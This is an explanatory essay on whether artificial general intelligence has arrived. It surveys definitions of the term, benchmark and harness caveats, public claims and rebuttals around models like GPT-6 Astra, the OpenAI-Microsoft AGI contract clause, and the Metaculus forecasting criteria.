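# Has AGI arrived? Benchmark results as criteria, and how predictions from around 2010 compare with the AI of the 2020s

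## What would it mean for AGI to have arrived?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches the breadth and level of human intellectual ability. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with "Welcome to the AGI era," as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived," according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

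Whether they are right depends partly on what the newest models can do, but also, to a surprising degree, on how AGI is defined. By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. So two people can agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

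### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which hardly anyone noticed. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind. They only had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle, and did not need to be conscious or resemble brains.

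The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came back around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence," as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. The obvious alternative was "strong AI," which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. Goertzel disliked it because it implied that existing systems were weak, even though the computer Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess. Philosophers also already used the term for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them.

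Goertzel was not entirely happy with the new name, AGI, because he wrote that no real intelligence is ever totally general and some systems are just more general than others. If generality comes in degrees, there is no natural threshold at which AGI arrives, so anyone who wants to say it has arrived must choose one.

Goertzel and his colleague Bruce Klein later held a workshop in 2006 and the first full AGI conference in Memphis in 2008. In an interview that Muehlhauser published as *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel said that many AI researchers had been keeping their AGI ambitions quiet to protect their reputations.

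These researchers wanted to set themselves apart from narrow AI, software that does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Superintelligence, meaning AI that goes well beyond human ability, differs from AGI in level of ability. Musser credits Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, with the observation that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. If generality alone is enough, AGI arrived with those models, which is what Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023.

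Most people who use the term also require some level of ability, but they disagree about how high. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans," which demands more than matching them. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Someone using that definition could accept everything OpenAI reports about Astra and still conclude that AGI has not arrived.

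### Four kinds of definition

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that this definition has two parts. The system has to be good at many kinds of work and do it without a person directing each step. The definition is attractive because nobody has to settle what intelligence is. Its main problem is that "most" could mean most tasks, most hours worked or most wages paid, and a system could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so on a strict reading AGI needs capable robots, but people who work in software tend to think only of desk jobs.

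Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind (now part of Google), described AGI in January 2026 as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can," in an interview that Kantrowitz published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026). Hassabis stressed the "all," in which he includes inventing a theory like general relativity, creating a new genre of art and controlling a body as well as an athlete does. Kantrowitz suggested that this sounded like superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed because individual people have done these things, so they are within what a human brain can do. That is a fair reply, but no individual has done all of them, so a system that met this definition would outdo every person who has ever lived in range, though not necessarily in peak ability.

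Legg sets a much lower bar, a system that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). He and Hassabis co-founded the same laboratory and both define AGI by cognitive range, but Legg's standard is the typical person and Hassabis's is the greatest people in history. Hassabis has also proposed a test of his standard that could in principle be run, which he calls the Einstein test. It would give an AI all the science known before 1901 and see whether it can derive Einstein's 1905 papers unaided, according to 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

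ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, defines AGI by learning efficiency. Its *ARC-AGI Series* describes AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans." The idea goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" as much skill as he likes. Chollet instead rates a system by how efficiently it acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks were from anything it had met. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, but one has played ten million games while the other read the rules and played twenty. Most people would call the second program more intelligent, and Chollet's definition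 is meant to capture that judgment.

ARC Prize explicitly rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence, though it grants that the definition describes a useful goal. The objection probably won't matter to a company buying accounting software, which has no reason to care how many ledgers the program was trained on, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know how AI handles problems nobody prepared it for. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, made a similar complaint to Musser, saying that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

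The remaining approach is to require an AI to pass every item on a list. In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind, Legg among them, named ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. Kahn reports that an AI would count as AGI if it at least matched the median adult in a representative sample on all ten. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a critic of Huang's announcement, has his own ten-point list and holds that Astra meets one or two of the points, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Lists are attractive because other people can check them. However, the choice of items largely determines the result, and under an all-or-nothing rule an AI that falls short on one item fails, however well it does on the rest.

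### One imagined system, several verdicts

Suppose a model proves new theorems and handles any office task that fits into a day, such as drafting a contract or filling in a tax return, but cannot learn a job. If a company deploys it in an accounts department in January, it is no more useful in June than on its first day. It still has not learned which client always pays late, or that the regional office fills in the form wrongly.

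This case is realistic. Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026) reports that Hassabis said in February 2026, "We train these systems, freeze them and put them out in the world," and added that they do not go on learning from experience.

The imagined system arguably meets OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, at least if one counts work task by task and leaves out manual labor. The case is weaker if one counts whole jobs, because employers pay partly for a person who gets better at the work. The system clearly fails Hassabis's standard. He told Kantrowitz that learning is almost a defining feature of AGI, and that "general" means being able to learn in any domain.

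Read literally, ARC Prize's definition rules the system out, since people learn over months and this system does not. But a puzzle test lasts only minutes or hours. A system could learn the rules of an unfamiliar game very quickly within one sitting, score at the human level, and retain nothing afterwards. It would then pass a test based on the definition without meeting the definition itself. If the definition is a list, the result depends on the items. The system would easily pass a list of mathematics and professional exams, but it would fail DeepMind's list of ten faculties on learning and probably on memory too.

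The accounts department could let the model keep notes and read them every morning, which would help, perhaps a lot. But Hassabis wants the model itself to change, and he said in January that nobody had yet worked out how to do this. People disagree about whether a model that keeps good notes but doesn't itself change has "learned the job", and the same disagreement comes up whenever someone reports a test score.

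### What a test result can settle

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. On OSWorld 2.0, for instance, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and OpenAI's previous model 65.7%, Business Standard reports. Such scores are good for comparing two models, but they don't show how either compares with a person unless people have been tested on the same tasks.

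That comparison figure is the human baseline, and "human-level" could refer to several different ones. For the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) ran a study with hundreds of participants and kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The study is good evidence that humans can do the tasks, but not that an ordinary person would get all of them right, so an AI that scores 100% might be well above the average participant. DeepMind's proposal uses the median adult as its baseline, and Einstein would be another.

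A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws in software, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. A saturated benchmark establishes a minimum level of ability on one kind of task, but it doesn't show how far a system exceeds that minimum or how well it does on other kinds of task.

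A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can matter as much as the model, so a score is incomplete without a description of it. Business Standard reports that on the interactive test ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup, which deletes its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with software that let it keep that reasoning. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare different companies' models on equal terms, but a person playing the same games would remember what they had just tried.

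Forecasters also need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a forecasting question or bet comes out. Consider the prediction "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2030." In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot do so reliably. That leaves open how long they talk, whether the judge is an expert and how many judges the machine has to fool, and these details decide the outcome. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that ran mostly on fixed rules and turned users' statements into questions, convinced some people that it understood them, and a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a Turing test competition in 2014 with almost no other human abilities, as Kahn recounts.

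A criterion for AGI can also be clear but irrelevant. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, Kahn writes, citing The Information. An accountant could check this, but a sufficiently good advertising business might meet the condition with ordinary software, while a brilliant system given away for free would never meet it. In remarks quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman has since said that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept."

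Much of the confusion about AGI comes from failing to distinguish whether a system passed a test, whether the test measures generality, and whether a forecast came true. The answers can easily differ, as they did for the chatbot Goostman. It passed under the rules of its competition, but the competition did not measure generality, since the chatbot could do little else. Someone who had bet in 2010 that a chatbot would win such a contest within five years would have rightly won the bet, even though AGI was not close.

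Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. To establish a pass, one checks the score, the harness and the rules. Generality is harder to establish, because one has to know how the system does on problems unlike those its developers prepared it for, and a high score may partly reflect what was in the training data. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warned of "new forms of benchmark contamination" because the leading models of that time reasoned well mainly in areas their knowledge already covered. ARC Prize did not take even Astra's 99.9% as proof of AGI, since the test's small environments are closed and rule-bound in a way that the real world is not.

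A forecast, by contrast, is judged by its wording and its date. If the criteria were a list of exams, the imagined system from the accounts department could resolve the question as "yes" while still being unable to identify which client pays late. Conversely, a forecaster would be wrong if a system that satisfied even Hassabis arrived a month after the deadline.

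## Who says AGI is already here, and who denies it?

People were announcing AGI as early as the spring of 2023, before Brockman and Huang did. Nearly every announcement used a different definition and a different kind of evidence, so they can't be combined into one growing case. Some are also much better argued than others.

### Early claims

In March 2023 a team at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper about OpenAI's model GPT-4. Despite the title, the team claimed only that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and "still incomplete" version of AGI. Kahn recalls that critics accused the team of hyping the model for commercial reasons, and Microsoft did agree that year to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited."

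The same year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the claim without the qualification. Their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still defends this, as Musser reports. He grants that a language model trains on a single task, predicting the next word, just as a chess engine trains only on chess. But he thinks predicting words is special because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete," meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much broader capacity.

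One objection is that language and reasoning can be separate in people. Some patients who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do math, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models. He may well be right, but his argument is only about breadth, and it would apply equally to a model that attempted every kind of question and got most of them wrong.

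In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's reasoning model o3 AGI on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He dismissed benchmarks and invited readers to ask o3 lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. This is weak evidence because the result depends on which questions readers ask and what they expected. Someone who mostly asks questions that have good written answers is testing a language model where it is strongest.

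Investors joined the debate in January 2026. *2026*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out." It breaks this into knowledge, which a model gets from its initial training; reasoning, which it does while answering; and iteration, which arrived with agents that can work for a long stretch and correct their own mistakes. The main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, finds them uninformative, and turns to recordings of conference talks. It checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter, looks for people who have been posting less lately (perhaps because they are tired of their jobs), and drafts an email to the one remaining candidate, all within 31 minutes.

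The example illustrates well what Sequoia Capital means by figuring things out, but it isn't a trial. Sequoia gives no success rate and doesn't report whether the candidate wrote back. It concedes that agents hallucinate, lose track of context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, and it estimates that an agent worked reliably for about 30 minutes. Few employers would say that a recruit who was reliable for only half an hour had figured out the job. Sequoia presents its definition as a working one by investors and claims no authority to propose a technical one.

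Brockman was more cautious at the time. When a Sequoia partner asked him in April whether he agreed, he said that, in his view, "we're about 80% of the way there," according to the interview transcript *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). He thought the models were smart enough if somebody gave them all the context.

### The essay in *Nature*

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego made the most careful case that AGI is already here. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes. Judging by Erika Johnson's account for the university and the passages in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the argument is roughly as follows.

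1. General intelligence means breadth and sufficient depth. A system has it if it can work in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and performs well in them instead of merely engaging with them.
2. It requires neither perfection nor universality, because no human being knows everything or can do every cognitive task. Nor does it require a humanlike mechanism or superhuman ability.
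3. People judge each other's intelligence from behavior, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and a fair comparison treats machines the same way.
4. Current language models supply this evidence at two levels. They converse well enough to pass a Turing test, and they perform like experts, with gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. A third level, revolutionary scientific discovery, is one that hardly any human reaches, so nobody can demand it.

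So if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too. For the first level, other researchers at the same university found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

The second premise matters most because it lets Chen and colleagues dismiss many familiar objections. Models hallucinate, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Models act only when prompted, but so did the oracle at Delphi, which could still count as intelligent if its answers were accurate. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

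The reply about the chess master is the weakest, because it assumes that intelligence is the skill a learner ends up with. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently the learner acquires that skill, and by his definition the player who learns chess faster is more intelligent, other things being equal. The reply on hallucination ignores whether mistakes are predictable. One commenter at Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that her mistakes would probably cluster there, whereas a model's mistakes are hard to predict.

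Another commenter, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency in the first premise. The essay starts from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. This definition already makes humans the measure, yet the essay later calls it "an anthropocentric bias" to demand a body. The essay could resolve this by saying that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, but Hassabis, who wants AGI to control a body as well as an athlete does, would not accept that.

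The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the third premise. He described an enormous look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but the only intelligence involved would be that of whoever wrote it. Although such a table would be larger than the visible universe, Maudlin's point is only that good outputs don't guarantee intelligence. Chen and colleagues can accept this principle because they treat behavior as accumulating evidence, not as proof.

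Maudlin's other example is harder for them to answer. A shopper in a grocery store can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learns that many people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit, a glance is no longer enough, and nobody would call her biased for doubting the apple. In the same way, Maudlin argues, knowing how engineers built a model is relevant when deciding what its behavior shows.

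*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, makes the more basic complaint that the question is a bad one. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of many abilities, so the answer is both yes and no. That is probably the most accurate short answer, but it doesn't help anyone who has to settle a bet or a contract.

### Does a good score show that a system can handle something new?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and then a longer version. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that their opponents have confused performance on well-known tasks with the flexible competence that "AGI" originally meant. Their empirical and conceptual arguments have not held up equally well.

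The critics' empirical argument is that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that companies increasingly train models on the tests or similar material, and that the resulting systems do worse in real settings that differ only slightly. They cite medical studies in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information, which suggests the models weren't using it, and then became unstable when the questions changed a little. They also cite economic evidence, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The medical evidence is stronger, because a productivity forecast depends on how quickly firms reorganize as well as on what the software can do. Chen and colleagues had also already objected that intelligence may produce profit but isn't defined by it.

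The conceptual argument is that the same behavior can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen before, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. Quattrociocchi and colleagues found something similar when they compared how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was marked in the input.

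This last study is the strongest part of the reply, though it is also a study of behavior. The researchers found the difference by examining the output in more detail than the final rating, which suggests that a misleading test can often be replaced with a better one, and that we can still judge machines by what they do. The 2007 definition by Legg and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, cited in the reply as the original standard, is also about performance. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and leaves open how the agent does it.

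As written, the *Nature* essay doesn't answer the point about novelty very well, because its second level of evidence includes Olympiad problems and PhD-level questions with known answers, which a company can prepare a model for. Its case has grown stronger in the months since, as models have helped solve open problems, whose solutions can't have been in the training data. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted the first such results, proofs of some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as rapid recombination of existing techniques, and added that certain Erdős problems had stayed open because few people cared about them. Then in November 2026, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reports, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model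 Claude. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so neglect can't explain why it had stayed open. One can still say that the proof recombines known techniques, but so does a great deal of human mathematics.

The critics' argument about novelty no longer holds in mathematics, and Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 weaken it further. It still stands for messier kinds of work. A computer can check every step of a proof, so a system working on one can find out when it has gone wrong, but there is no comparable check in a hospital ward or a sales office. Alpöge was also involved throughout, which fits the critics' claim that models depend on people to set up and correct their work.

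The essay's best reply is that it is unfair to require a machine to show reliability in every setting when nobody requires this of a person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't answer this directly, but one possible answer, which resembles Maudlin's fruit example, is that people's abilities tend to come together. A medical student who passes her final exams can almost certainly also find the right room, notice that the chart belongs to another patient and remember tomorrow what the consultant told her today. Her exam can be narrow because these other abilities usually accompany the ones it tests. Nobody can assume this of a language model, so a narrow exam is weaker evidence, and asking for more is not a double standard.

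Similar outputs can come from different processes, which justifies demanding more and different tests but not rejecting whatever they show. If a critic gives this same reply to every new result, no result could change their position, and the disagreement is no longer about what AI can do.

### From a billion-dollar company to "the AGI era"

Huang first said that AGI had been achieved in March 2026, on the podcaster Lex Fridman's show. Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and asked whether this might happen within five to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered. He added that Fridman had specified $1 billion but had not said the company must stay worth that much forever.

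Later in the same conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 agents like OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, building Nvidia at "zero percent." Kahn takes this as proof that Huang knew AGI in any fuller sense had not arrived. Huang's statements are strictly consistent, because an AI that built a billion-dollar company would satisfy Fridman's definition even if the company collapsed within weeks. But that definition leaves out a large part of general intelligence, including whatever it took to keep Nvidia going for 33 years and through a near-bankruptcy.

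Astra came out on September 3. Fried reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman stressed that Astra can operate a computer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he explained that until recently a model could use a program only if someone had written a special connector for it, while a model that works from the screen with a mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program a person can. This is a real argument for generality, but it applies to computer work, where the charter's standard of "economically valuable work" is also easiest to meet.

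Brockman was vaguer about the date. He told Stratechery that the first AGI might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, but that "somewhere in there" he expected to "cross most people's AGI threshold." He admitted that OpenAI had once imagined a single moment that everyone would recognize, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all." The company never officially adopted his view. Its launch posts listed benchmark results but didn't mention AGI (The Next Web, 2026). Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term," according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

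Three days later, Huang made the claim without hedging. According to Fortune (2026), his post credited the 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors on which OpenAI had trained Astra (he had first written 300,000 and then deleted it). He had earlier borrowed a definition of AGI, but this time he gave none. Marcus replied within hours that there were "no evidence and no definitions" and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) likewise found no stated test behind either man's claim.

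Forrester, a consultancy, nonetheless agreed with Huang's conclusion. It complained that independent critics keep moving the definition of AGI toward superintelligence, and that several of the conditions in Marcus's public bet about AGI are conditions for superintelligence instead. The complaint is fair for some critics, and it also applies to Hassabis's definition. It doesn't apply to Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, who compares AI with a child. He told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

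The most useful later assessment comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Anthropic's next model in November. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, unusually starts by defining AGI, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. By this standard, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI," because it still falls well behind people in some parts of a task.

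Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects towns are planning, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before any customer had paid, partly because he doubted that Fable could handle the sales and marketing, so nobody knows whether the business would have worked. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

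Mollick also asked Fable for original research. Fable found that when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, and that they fell by about as much when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He also had Fable rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and Fable did not identify the problem until he complained.

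This evidence avoids much of the worry about benchmarks, because the tasks were open-ended and nobody could have trained Fable on them. But it is weaker than a benchmark score in another way, because one person chose the tasks, ran each once or a few times and judged the results himself. His findings don't clearly support either those who say AGI is here or those who deny it. The remaining failures are seldom gross errors. They are failures of taste and of judging when to stop, which are hard to test because people disagree about them too.

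By late November some people were claiming more than AGI. Elon Musk, who has a large stake in the AI business, responded to the Riemann proof by announcing that superintelligence had arrived, but he gave no specific evidence and named no model, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. Other users objected that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars that outperform people already carry paying passengers, NDTV reports. LeCun was arguing about superintelligence, but his examples also count against AGI under a definition that includes physical skill, such as Hassabis's. They are irrelevant under Mollick's.

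### Missing abilities, and a different objection

Hassabis denies that AI is complete, chiefly because models do not go on learning after their release. Early in 2026 he said AGI "could arrive in 5 years," according to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

Brockman has an answer to Hassabis. He told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model stores memories in its parameters or writes them on a scratchpad, as long as the whole system learns from the user and adapts to their needs. He added that writing things down had gone further "than is almost reasonable." Good notes are probably enough for many jobs. His answer is less convincing for skills that people can't write down, such as sensing what a nervous client really wants. How far notes can go is an empirical question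 that neither man has settled.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, drew up a longer list in the months before Astra. He said nearly anyone could still outdo the models of that time at completing projects that last several days, simple web navigation, dealing with swindlers (while running a vending machine, for instance), learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be. The models couldn't beat children at Pokémon. Some people told him that the models already had the raw intelligence and only needed the right software around them. He replied that several of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that AGI hasn't arrived if that software has yet to be built.

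Part of this list is out of date, since Brockman singles out operating a computer as Astra's great advance. Other items have held up better. For example, Mollick doubts whether Fable could be left alone with a business, which is close to Todd's vending machine example.

Todd's more original objection is that insisting AGI is already here is "rhetorically deflationary". He thinks the human level matters because AI's effects should change there. An AI with a narrower range than a person is a tool that makes people more productive, as electricity and computers did while growth continued at about 2% a year. An AI that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce. It could also do AI research and so speed up its own development, which might lead to explosive growth or to people losing control. If people hear that AGI has arrived and then see an ordinary year,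 they will conclude that AGI was never a big deal, just when they should be preparing for it.

This argument is about which words to use, and it would hold even if AI plainly met some reasonable definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues could reply that intelligence is different from its effects, and both sides would be right. There are also rhetorical reasons to use the word. People who refuse to use it until the economy has visibly changed may warn others too late, and Brockman used "the AGI era" to argue that safety and security were becoming the bottleneck in development. Todd advises avoiding the word where possible and naming the specific ability instead, such as automating AI research, to which he gave about a 25% chance before 2029. This advice is hard to fault, though he admits that no more precise term has caught on.

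### Who gains from the label

Nvidia sells AI chips, and TechSpot thought Huang sounded in both of his declarations as though he was trying to sell more of them. Sequoia's partners invest in start-ups and closed their essay by urging founders to build agents. The deniers also have stakes, though smaller ones. Marcus has spent years arguing that language models won't lead to AGI, and he has a bet on it. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to give little weight to a bare announcement and more to an argument that someone else can check.

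For almost seven years, the AGI label also had financial consequences under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies," a phrase that *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces through the companies' public statements. Anything that counted as AGI fell outside the deal, and at the time OpenAI's nonprofit board was reportedly to decide when AGI had been reached. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI, because it could keep the technology to itself, and Microsoft stood to lose.

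That may explain the peculiar threshold of $100 billion in profits that the companies later agreed on. According to the reporting that Willison quotes, this was about the most profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. The threshold makes sense as protection for investors, because AGI would not count as reached until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay them what they were owed.

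Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the clause in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Much less now depended on the verdict, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that came after AGI. But a confirmed declaration would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged.

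Two months later they dropped both. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the words about technology progress that the clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this. Field adds in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that the panel is gone too, and that OpenAI may never have to announce AGI.

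So when Brockman said in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, his statement didn't change what either company owed the other. Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have required OpenAI to persuade a panel of experts.

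## How do forecasting questions and bets define AGI, and have their conditions been met?

People who bet on AGI have to define it so that someone can decide who won. The most widely quoted definitions come from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. Since 2020 it has run two questions about when AGI will arrive, one with easier conditions than the other. Each has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasters, and both were still open in the second half of 2026.

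### The two Metaculus questions

The easier question opened in January 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. To count, an AI has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest, and its silver medal was for fooling the judges in a text-only chat. Nobody ever won it.
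2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," for example, "it" has to be the trophy.
3. Match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600.
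4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all four. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or report its progress while playing, so a developer can't simply combine four specialized programs. The original wording also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus later dropped this limit, which outsiders could hardly have checked because AI companies rarely disclose their training data.

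Metaculus now calls this question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In August 2020 it added a harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with tasks that some humans, but not necessarily all, can do. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a copy from February 2026, lists the criteria. The AI must pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions chosen to unmask it. Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in subjects from law to physics. Finally, it must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first attempt at each.

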